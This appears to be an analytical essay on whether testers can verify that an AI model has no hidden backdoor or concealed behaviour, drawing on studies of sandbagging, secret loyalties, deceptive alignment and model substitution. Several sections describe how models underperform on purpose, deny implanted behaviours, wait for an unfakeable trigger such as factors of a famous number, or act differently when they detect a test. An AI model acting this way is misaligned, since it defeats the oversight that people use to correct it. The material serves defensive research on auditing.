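The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, met the same problem in TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a classifier that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools usually have a playing field and military bases usually don't, so the classifier may learn to treat a playing field as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could hide a base by building a football pitch on it. The trigger works like a planted one, but no one holds a key to it, and an analyst who studied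 the classifier's mistakes could discover it as easily as the army could.

Reese and colleagues also tested how strong unplanted triggers are. They computed the most effective patches they could for clean and backdoored classifiers of traffic signs. The programme's planted triggers were small shapes on the sign itself, and they worked almost every time. No computed patch of that form worked on more than 80% of images, except for patches that reproduced a planted trigger. The team concluded that unplanted triggers are real but weaker than planted ones, and saw no sign that unplanted triggers had distorted the programme's detector scores.

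The patches in the earlier study were stronger, probably because that team searched for many kinds of trigger while the IARPA team searched for only one. Developers had also trained many of the traffic-sign models to resist adversarial examples.

The search for weaknesses in the backdoored models often led to the backdoor. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class of sign with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong class as the trigger. No such search would find a valid signature, because a nearly valid signature has no effect on the model's output and so gives the search nothing to improve on.

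Unplanted triggers can also be conditions that nobody would think of as a pattern, such as the time of day. Reese and colleagues describe a way to find these from test results. Take the test images of one class and divide them into those that meet a condition and those that don't. If the classifier gets a share p of the first group wrong and a share p′ of the second, and the groups contain n and n′ images, the score is

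z = (p − p′) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)(1/n + 1/n′)),

where p₀ is the share it gets wrong in both groups together. If the condition makes no difference, the score will usually be between −2 and 2.

The team tried this on a classifier of satellite images. For military facilities, the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 scored −14.3 and a band of map zones scored −15.5. The team had picked the most extreme score from nearly 2,000 conditions for each of about 60 classes, so luck alone could produce a score with a magnitude of 4 or 5, but not 14. The cause is less clear because the method assumes that the conditions are independent. Imaging satellites tend to pass over a region at the same time each day, so the hour and the map zones may reflect the same pattern.

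### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

As Reese and colleagues note, very few researchers have studied triggers that nobody planted in language models. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a possible case in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the model on its own machines so that no outside filter could affect the answers.

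The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the instructions. One version said only that the model was a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added details irrelevant to the task, such as that the code was for a financial institution or that the customer was in Taiwan. The researchers sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and had another language model grade the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person also graded, the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

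CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when the instructions had no added details, and in 27.2% when they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

On its own, the Tibet figure is weak evidence. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so the formula from the satellite study gives a z of about 2.2. With 120 versions compared with the plain one, about two would score that high by chance even if none of the details mattered. The finding is more convincing because several of the versions that stood out were on subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive.

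The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often worked out a detailed plan first, then replied that it couldn't help. The researchers ran it without a filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine why the code got worse, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, which could then have affected its coding. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this kind of effect, where training on one narrow matter changes a model's behaviour on others.

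More queries would not show whether the behaviour was intended, because an accident and deliberate sabotage could produce the same answers. A saboteur who wanted to escape blame might aim for a shift of this size, since a model that wrote insecure code for every Tibetan customer would look much more suspicious. CrowdStrike had all the weights and still couldn't tell whether the shift was deliberate. DeepSeek's training data and internal records would be better evidence.

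Finding the behaviour was much easier than explaining it. CrowdStrike says that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, but testers could have found this one without anticipating it, by trying 10,000 topics and comparing each with one large set of plain requests. About 620 answers per topic would give them an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 19% to 27.2%, with a one in ten chance of any false alarm across all the topics. That comes to 6.2 million answers, which the rival testers could collect within their ten million queries.

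### When the test itself is the cue

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that leading models can already do this. The paper studies sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. A developer could cause sandbagging by accident, for example by trying to make a model forget dangerous knowledge but only teaching it not to show that knowledge.

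This kind of behaviour need not have rare triggers. If a model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of testing, most of its ordinary traffic may be triggers. The 3/N bound gives no protection in that case, because test queries don't come from the same distribution as everyday ones.

Testers can imitate the cue, though, which they can't do with a signature. The model has to infer from the prompt whether it is in a test, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it misclassifies a test as real use once in 1,000 queries, ten million queries give testers 10,000 chances to see the hidden behaviour. The host state can improve those odds by replaying real users' queries, but rival testers don't have those queries and have to write convincing imitations.

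Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations, ran a game to see whether testers could catch sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, doing worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have odd, harmless habits, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models, using any method except further training.

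The second team classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average. Transcripts and prompts misled the team most, because the harmless habits looked suspicious. Tools that read the models' internal activity did better, but the habits triggered false alarms there too.

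For another 80 person-hours, the second team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But some honest models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. A host state that mainly wants to know what its model can do could use this training without deciding whether the model was sandbagging, but rival testers who can only send queries couldn't train it.

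### Searching for behaviours that researchers have implanted

In other exercises, testers try to work out a model's hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, using a model secretly trained to seek high scores from the system that rated its answers. Three of the four teams discovered this objective.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and implanted each one with four training recipes. Every recipe included training the model not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each investigation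 counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which gave the model many different pieces of text to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The training recipe mattered at least as much as the tool. The agent's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on models from the easiest recipe and 22.2% on those from the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the tools that read the model's internal activity made the results slightly worse on average.

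In one case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model began inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models reproducing their training data, which lets it recover triggers that a poisoned model has memorised. An unplanted behaviour may not come from a concentrated set of training examples, in which case the model's output would reveal less about it.

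Sheshadri and colleagues are cautious about their results for a related reason. Implanting one behaviour through a short course of extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, while behaviours that emerge from ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find. The agent also knew that each model had a behaviour to find, and the researchers could check its guesses against the right answer, which nobody can do for a behaviour that emerged by itself.

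The sandbagging game could make unplanted sandbagging look either harder or easier to deal with than it is. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than accidental sandbaggers, partly because they don't write out reasoning about it that testers could read. But restoring a password-locked model to full performance may be easier than restoring one that underperforms deliberately. The exercises measure how well testers do against particular training methods, and nobody knows which method comes closest to an unplanted case.

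### A cue that testers cannot fake

Testers could reproduce every cue described so far by typing a word, drawing a patch or writing a realistic prompt. A capable model could in principle hide a behaviour by making it depend on a cue that testers can't reproduce.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues used the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that cooperates while it sees signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. Christiano and colleagues say that deceptive alignment was their reason for studying backdoors. In their comparison, the game's original function f is a fully cooperative model, f\* is the deceptive one, and the distribution D is the training data. The trigger x\* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

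Alignment researchers often illustrate the worst case with a model that cooperates unless its prompt contains the two prime factors of a particular published number. The number has about 600 digits, and nobody is known to have found its factors. The model can easily check a pair of factors by multiplying them, but no existing computer can find them. Testers could therefore know exactly which input would stop the model cooperating and still be unable to produce it.

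The behaviour would then be unelicitable, like a signature-based backdoor, although nobody had planted it. Unlike with such a backdoor, no one would hold a key unless whoever created the number had kept the factors. Anyone who saw the factors once could also reuse them in any prompt, whereas a signature works on only one input.

To act on its aims, the model would need a cue that is missing from tests but appears in real use. The operator can record real use and replay it in the next test, so the best cue would be something new. Factors of the famous number might qualify, because their appearance would suggest that someone had built a large quantum computer and that the world had changed since the tests. Testers could fake the cue after that, but the model might already have acted.

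Christiano and colleagues note that the parallel is flawed because their game requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model doesn't face that requirement, but its behaviour has to arise from its design and training data. They also doubt defences that rely on learning. Copies trained to imitate a deceptive model might learn to deceive too, since a similar process produced the original deception.

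They see more promise in mechanistic defences, which might detect the step where the model determines whether it is in training. Such a defence would have to work on networks that are very hard to interpret. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic obfuscation, but find it much more plausible that a network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, without anyone having scrambled it. However, a developer looking for deception has the training data and a record of the whole training process, while a bank checking Snoogle's classifier has neither.

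### Whether ordinary training could produce one

The main argument against comparing unplanted behaviours to undetectable backdoors is that training can install only behaviours that can be learned. Kaneko proves this for triggers that enter a model through labelled examples. Honest training seems even less likely to produce a cryptographic lock, because it contains no secret for the lock to depend on. The known cases fit this argument. For example, models learned to rely on playing fields because they were common in the data and helped predict labels, and anyone with similar data can notice them too.

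The factoring cue is a hard case for this argument because no training example contains the factors. Kaneko's bound weights a defender's mistakes on triggers by how often triggers occur in the training distribution, so mistakes on triggers that never occur there don't count. A defender could learn the rule "nothing is a trigger", be right on every training example, and still miss the factoring cue. The theorem remains true, but it covers only triggers from the training distribution.

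A model could arrive at the factoring cue by combining things that training taught it. It would need to know the famous number, be able to multiply, understand that developers test models, and have an aim that it expected the developers to oppose. Training can produce each of these without any examples of the finished behaviour. Learnability therefore doesn't rule out a well-hidden cue in a model that can reason, though it makes one unlikely in a simple classifier.

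Reasoning would also make the behaviour easier to expose than a signature check built into the weights. A language model would probably have to write out its working or use a calculator to multiply two 300-digit numbers exactly. Testers who can see the working could read it, and testers who control the calculator could make it report a false match. If the model checked only the last ten digits as a shortcut, testers could easily construct two numbers whose product ended in the right digits. The attacker in the cryptographic proofs avoids such shortcuts by building in an exact check.

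The model would also have to settle on the same cue in every conversation, usually without any memory of the others. A famous number would be a natural choice for that reason, but testers could guess it too. Knowing the cue wouldn't help them produce the factors, but if they could see more than the model's final answers, they would know what to look for in its reasoning or internal activity.

Training would not specifically reward the model for waiting for such a cue, but it would also do little to remove the behaviour, since the cue never appears during training. The argument that unplanted behaviours resemble planted backdoors therefore depends on whether training gives a model an aim worth hiding. The known triggers in ordinary classifiers and the DeepSeek-R1 result don't help answer that question, because neither requires the model to have an aim.

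An unplanted behaviour can become better hidden without anyone intending it. If a developer tests a model, trains away the faults that appear and repeats this until the tests find nothing, the process also selects for faults that the tests miss. Something similar happened in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, where planted backdoors became harder to detect after adversarial training. How well an unplanted behaviour is hidden would still depend on the developer's tests, so outsiders with different tests might find it.

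### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Testers can sometimes estimate how often an unplanted behaviour will appear before they have seen it. Jones and colleagues do this by extrapolating from the queries that came closest to producing the behaviour. Extrapolating a hundredfold, as they did, from ten million queries would reach a billion, which is one day's use in the rival testers' case, but they tried the method only up to 90,000 queries.

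The method works only when failure rates vary smoothly from one query to the next. It might handle a politically loaded word that makes insecure code somewhat more likely. With the factoring cue, two models could give the same answers to every prompt that doesn't contain the factors. Their ten worst test queries and the resulting forecasts would then be identical, even if one of the models misbehaved every time it saw the factors.

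The z-score that Reese and colleagues use has a similar limit, because they require at least five right and five wrong answers in each group. If a condition holds for one query in 100,000 and makes the model fail half the time, testers need about a million random queries to collect ten cases. They must also have thought of sorting the answers by that condition. If a trigger always works, the group of queries containing it will never include five right answers, so the z-score can't be used. Testers would be unlikely to overlook ten failures out of ten, but they would first have to send queries that contained the trigger.

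Both methods also assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If it responds differently when it detects a test, a forecast made from test queries predicts only its behaviour in further tests. The host state can check for this by applying the same method to a sample of real traffic. A large gap between the two forecasts would be a reason to investigate.

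## What a rival state's experts can learn

The rival testers report finding no hidden behaviour in the host state's model after ten million queries. How far this should reassure their government depends on which backdoors seemed likely beforehand and on whether the testers queried the model that the host really uses.

### What the theorems cover

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for every training procedure, an attacker has some way to plant a backdoor that every efficient black-box tester will miss. The theorem doesn't show that the host's model contains such a backdoor, and it gives no estimate of how many models do.

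The theorem also assumes that testers choose their method before the attacker draws the key at random. Without this condition it would be false, because for any backdoored model, a test program with a working trigger already written into it would succeed immediately. But nobody can write that program without help from someone who has the key.

Motivation and skill don't make up for the missing key. The theorem covers every efficient method, including those not yet invented, and a team with ten times the budget would have only ten times the chance of success, which would still be negligible.

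An informant can help because the proof assumes that testers know nothing about the signing key. Even an informant without the key could leak an old trigger for the testers to replay. An informant who knows only that the model contains a signature check can't help them produce a trigger, but gives the testers' government a good reason to ask for the weights.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among six layers of verification that states could build. These three are simpler than the technical layers and have precedents, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret data centre needs a large staff, but adding a signature check to a finished model might take only one or two engineers, which would leave far fewer people who could reveal it.

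Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume it may contain a planted backdoor. This is sound advice about what to guard against, but a government also needs an estimate of how large the risk is, which the theorem can't provide.

### Why a failure counts for more than a clean report

If the testers find a prompt that makes the model misbehave, anyone with access to the model can run the prompt and see the result, so the host's engineers don't have to trust the testers. A report that the tests found nothing can't be checked this way, because repeating the same tests shows only that they find nothing again.

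If testers with query-only access found a failure, the host could secretly change the model before anyone repeated the prompt, then deny that the answer ever appeared. The two states could prevent this by agreeing on a fixed version of the model and having the server digitally sign every answer. The testers could then show a third party a signed transcript even if the behaviour had disappeared.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies the same asymmetry to regulation. It reviews 21 laws, recommendations and voluntary frameworks and finds that many treat test results as evidence that a model has no hidden objective. It argues that tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

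A clean test record is no evidence against a signature-based backdoor, but it is some evidence against a backdoor that is imperfectly concealed. A backdoor that sometimes misfires on inputs close to its trigger will sometimes show up in the test record.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the rival government starts out believing that the testers catch three in four learned backdoors, catch no cryptographic ones, and never mistake an ordinary fault for a backdoor. A learned backdoor here means one the model acquired from poisoned training examples, and a cryptographic backdoor is one whose trigger requires a forged signature. The numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works.

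| | Belief before testing | Chance of a clean report | Belief after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted backdoor | 90% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Learned backdoor | 8% | 25% | 2.1% |
| Cryptographic backdoor | 2% | 100% | 2.1% |

Each number in the last column is the product of the first two numbers in its row, divided by the overall chance of a clean report, which is 0.90 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.94.

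The clean report was useful because it cut the total probability of a planted backdoor from 10% to 4.3%. The entire drop came from the lower probability of a learned backdoor. The probability of a cryptographic backdoor rose slightly, from 2% to 2.1%, because the testers had ruled out some of the alternatives.

More testing soon stops helping. A second, independent round with the same success rate would lower the probability of a learned backdoor to 0.5%, but raise that of a cryptographic backdoor to nearly 2.2%. No number of further rounds could bring the total probability of a backdoor below 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. An honest model stays 45 times as likely as one with a cryptographic backdoor, because undetectability means that both are almost equally likely to produce a clean report.

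A more suspicious government would learn much less. If it initially put the probability of a cryptographic backdoor at 20%, a learned one at 8% and neither at 72%, it would put the probability of a cryptographic backdoor at about 21% after reading the report. The report could therefore reassure a neutral observer but leave the host's main rival as worried as before.

### How many learned backdoors would testers catch?

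A catch rate of three in four may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues' automated agent discovered implanted behaviours in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation. If the rival testers caught only one learned backdoor in three, finding nothing would lower the probability of a learned backdoor from 8% to 5.5%, instead of to 2.1%.

Researchers have recently begun to test for secret loyalties, which make a model covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group while it otherwise appears normal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a paper that classifies them by how broad the conditions for activation are, from a narrow trigger to the model's own continuous judgement, and by how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. The cryptographic proofs help an attacker only with narrow triggers. A model that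 decides for itself when to act may act often, which gives testers more chances to notice the loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open-weight model (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to favour one politician. When a user showed extreme views that would benefit this politician, the model encouraged them to act on those views, for example through sabotage, in about 70% of conversations. It did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user lacked such views, and in at most 1% of conversations that involved a different politician.

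The researchers then tried five simple auditing techniques, such as asking the model directly or having it continue a half-written reply. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model was loyal to never uncovered the loyalty with these techniques, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger it. Auditors who knew the politician's identity but not the kind of user succeeded at most 17% of the time with any technique. Petri, an automated auditing agent, also failed to distinguish the loyal models from unmodified ones when it wasn't told who the politician was.

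Each technique in these audits produced only 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, so zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The rival testers could use a tenth of their queries to try 1,000 politicians with 1,000 prompts each, and look for one whom the model treated differently from the rest. When Lamerton and Roger gave auditors both the politician and the condition, the simple techniques brought out the behaviour in 18% of answers for the right politician and 4–8% for four others. That gap would be easy to see with 1,000 prompts per politician. The testers would still have to guess the right kind of conversation, and their remaining nine million queries would allow nine more guesses.

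*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a loyalty to a specific principal gives defenders somewhere to start looking. Defenders have no comparable starting point when the trigger is a password. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, suggests that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models, but that loyalties triggered by a password would be very hard to catch. The catch rate for learned backdoors is therefore an average over easy and hard cases, and an attacker who expects testing will choose a hard one.

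### Who controls the server

The calculation so far assumes that the testers were querying the same model as everyone else. But under query-only access, they see only what the host's server sends back. The host issued their accounts, so the server can identify their queries and send them to a clean copy, while sending everyone else's to a backdoored model. This takes no cryptography, and the clean copy contains no backdoor for the testers to find.

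*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that a dishonest host might recognise tests from the prompts or the internet addresses they come from, but that this may be difficult. Recognising them is easy when the testers are official visitors. The testers could make it harder by also sending queries through ordinary customers' accounts, but not if only the host's own agencies use the model.

The host could also serve everyone the same clean model and put an ordinary program in front of it. The program checks each prompt for a valid signature and sends any prompt that has one to a second, malicious model. From outside, this looks exactly like a backdoor in the weights, but a tester given the clean model's weights would find nothing. Kaneko excludes such arrangements from his theorem and treats controlling what the system can connect to as the defense against them.

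*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to detect a commercial version of the problem, in which a company charges for an expensive model and secretly answers some requests with a cheaper one. Classifiers that could identify different models from their writing about 98% of the time did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model. Asking the model what it was didn't work either, because models seldom know such details about themselves and the provider can instruct them to claim another identity. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and use the genuine model only for those.

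Newer methods do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. Occasional substitution of another model adds such answers, whereas honest changes in settings shift all of a model's answers together. *API-TAIL* reports detecting low rates of substitution from text alone with few queries. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check for testers who have a trusted copy of the model. They rerun the same prompts on that copy with the same random seed, which leaves the provider almost no freedom in what to answer. This check identified a heavily compressed model almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output.

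These methods compare the model with a trustworthy version of it, which the rival testers don't have. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes auditors who take their reference from a source such as the developer's own service, but the rival state's testers distrust that service. The paper also sorts dishonest providers by effort: some substitute another model without looking at the traffic, some send recognised test prompts to the genuine model, and some try to imitate the genuine model's answers.

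A company that wants to save money has to substitute a large share of its answers, which makes the substitution easier for auditors to detect, but a state hiding a backdoor doesn't need to change nearly as many. Its clean and backdoored models could give identical answers to every ordinary prompt, so comparing the answers that testers and the public receive would show no difference. Even with a trusted copy, random spot checks would probably miss a few triggered answers. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers all matched the copy, the upper bound on the mismatch rate would be one in 1,000, which is a million mismatches a day for a model that answers a billion queries a day.

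Substitution changes the illustrative calculation more than cryptography does. Suppose half of the hosts whose models contain a learned backdoor would show testers a clean copy. The testers would then catch three-quarters of the backdoors in the other half, or 37.5% of all learned backdoors. After a clean report, the probability of a learned backdoor would be 5.2%, and that of a cryptographic one 2.1%. Most of the remaining risk would come from learned backdoors in models that the testers never saw.

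### What each level of access leaves open

There are reasons besides the 2022 proofs to doubt black-box testing. According to Lamerton and Roger, Casper and colleagues had argued by 2024 that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite that work and conclude that black-box evaluations are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. They recommend also examining the weights and auditing the training data.

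The table compares four levels of access. At every level, the host could also use a different model or add a check outside the weights, unless the testers can verify what is running on the server.

| Access | Planted behaviours that remain possible | Unplanted behaviours that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Signature-based backdoors, and learned backdoors with rare triggers | Those with rare cues, or that disappear when the model recognises a test |
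| Weights | Backdoors hidden in random first layers or obfuscated networks, signature checks that testers can see but not trigger, and learned backdoors that scanners miss | Those that current tools can't find in the weights |
| Weights and training records | Backdoors planted through random numbers, disguised poisoned examples, and anything that false records conceal | The same, though testers can trace some to the data |
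| Verified training, with trusted random numbers | Backdoors from poisoned examples in the agreed data | The same |

With a copy of the weights, the testers can inspect the model's internals, train it further, and run it in private, where the host can't recognise them or adapt to their methods. No one has proved that a backdoor can be white-box undetectable in an ordinarily trained language model, and no one has a scanner that reliably shows such a model has none, so testers with this level of access have to rely on experiments instead of theorems.

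Seth and Sankarapu want governments to supplement voluntary pre-release testing with evidence from inside the model. They point to probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Like the probes that caught sleeper agents, these can flag a backdoor only when someone uses it, so they would be little help to testers who don't know the trigger.

If the attacker planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data, training records could supply the labelled triggers that Kaneko's defender needs. Testers who found the poisoned examples could learn the rule, use it to recognise other triggers, and show the host which records caused the problem.

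Poisoned examples might be easy to find in a small data set. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random conversations from each training set for signs of trouble. It picked out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, or about three conversations per sample, though less precisely than at higher shares.

Finding poisoned documents would be far harder in the original training data of a large model. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens whose developer filters out 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents getting through are enough for a backdoor, the attacker needs to submit about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.0003% of the total. Someone reading documents of similar length at random from the unfiltered data would have to read about 350,000 to expect to find a poisoned one. The testers would need a good idea of what they were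 looking for, and they would have to trust that the host hadn't removed the poisoned documents from the records.

Verified training would guard against false training records, and trusted random numbers would rule out backdoors hidden in randomly generated first layers. Neither would prevent poisoned data or behaviours that nobody planted.

### What verification plans ask for

Testers have to establish both which model is in use and how it behaves, but most proposals for international agreements treat these as separate questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the authenticity of model evaluations as a goal in its own right, alongside locating computing power and checking that a known data centre isn't running a large training run. Substituting a different model for the one in use undermines a test from the start. Even when testers know which model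 they have, the black-box theorem limits what they can learn about its behaviour.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies:

- Limited assurance relies on queries and a small amount of private information over a few weeks. It can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, but no intentional concealment.
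- Moderate assurance takes months and adds partial access to the model's internals. Auditors also check that the model they examined is the one in use. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.
- High assurance adds the weights, the training data and continuous monitoring over several years. Sophisticated deception could still defeat it.
- Very high assurance, which the researchers call "treaty-grade", adds tamper-evident records, checks built into the hardware and inspections at short notice. It should hold up against a well-funded opponent who tries to cheat.

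By these standards, the rival testers are doing an unusually thorough version of the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues think that verifying cooperation between the United States and China may need the highest level, which they say is not yet feasible but might be by late 2027 if major investment begins soon. They give rough cost estimates of $300,000 for the lowest level and several million dollars a year for the higher ones, so the money would matter less to a state than the secrets it would have to reveal.

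Hardware checks raise the question of whose hardware to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) lists proposals including secure areas inside chips, devices that watch the data moving to and from memory, and tamper-proof enclosures. A secure area can report which weights a machine is running, but the report is only as trustworthy as the chip, and a state might reasonably doubt a chip its rival designed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that determined states will be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

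If the engineers succeed, the host could seal its model in hardware that both states trust, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and prove that every answer came from those weights. The testers could query the model but not copy it. Many proposals aim for something like this because it protects the host's secrets. It would prevent the host from substituting a different model. If the fingerprint also covered the surrounding software and instructions, it would rule out a check on the server too.

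It would also recreate the exact conditions of the black-box theorem. The testers would know which model they were querying, but a signature check inside it would be no easier to trigger. The two states could instead let an agreed program inspect the weights inside the sealed hardware and release only its verdict. Such a program could look for an explicit signature check without revealing the rest of the model. Both sides would have to examine the program first, because it could be written to leak the weights or to always report that they were clean.

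*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that countries begin with joint evaluations and exchanges of methods, then gradually explore recognising each other's results. It also suggests exploring hardware checks and privacy-preserving audits. Countries could safely recognise each other's reports of failures from the start, since anyone with access to the model can reproduce the failures. They should be more cautious about recognising reports that found no failures, and those reports should state what access the testers had and whether they could confirm which model was answering.

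### Two ways to read the results

On a pessimistic reading, adversarial testing provides no evidence about deliberate deception. A host that plans to cheat and knows that testers are coming will choose a backdoor they can't find. In the illustrative calculation, the 8% chance of a learned backdoor would shift to the cryptographic case, raising it to 10%. A clean report would leave it at 10%. Better testers would only give dishonest hosts more reason to switch to cryptographic backdoors.

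This is a fair conclusion about a capable host that controls its own model. But other people might deceive both the testers and the host. By Kaneko's argument, a data supplier who controls only the training labels can't switch to a cryptographic backdoor. A contractor also can't easily add a signature check if the host's officials compare the delivered weights with earlier copies. Testing can still find backdoors that these people planted, as well as cruder deception by the host, such as a false claim that the model can't help write malicious software.

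On the opposite reading, the theorems hardly matter, because a host has easier ways to cheat. Forethought supports part of this argument. It suggests that replacing a deployed model with a secretly loyal one could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack, and suspects that leading AI companies can't yet reliably prevent such a swap. A host that controls the server needs even less effort to deceive visiting testers. As long as that is true, forged signatures shouldn't be a government's main worry.

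But the easier methods have remedies that the cryptographic one lacks. Trusted hardware could expose a swapped model, and inspecting the software could expose a check on the server. Neither would help testers trigger a signature-based backdoor in a model whose weights they can't examine. The black-box theorem therefore matters more as verification improves, until the testers or a program they trust can read the weights.

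Supporters of this second reading can also point out that most of the faults testers find will be accidental. Insecure code, bad advice and failed safeguards can harm people even if the host deceives no one. The host usually wants to fix these faults as much as its rival wants to find them, and the host's engineers can confirm each one themselves.
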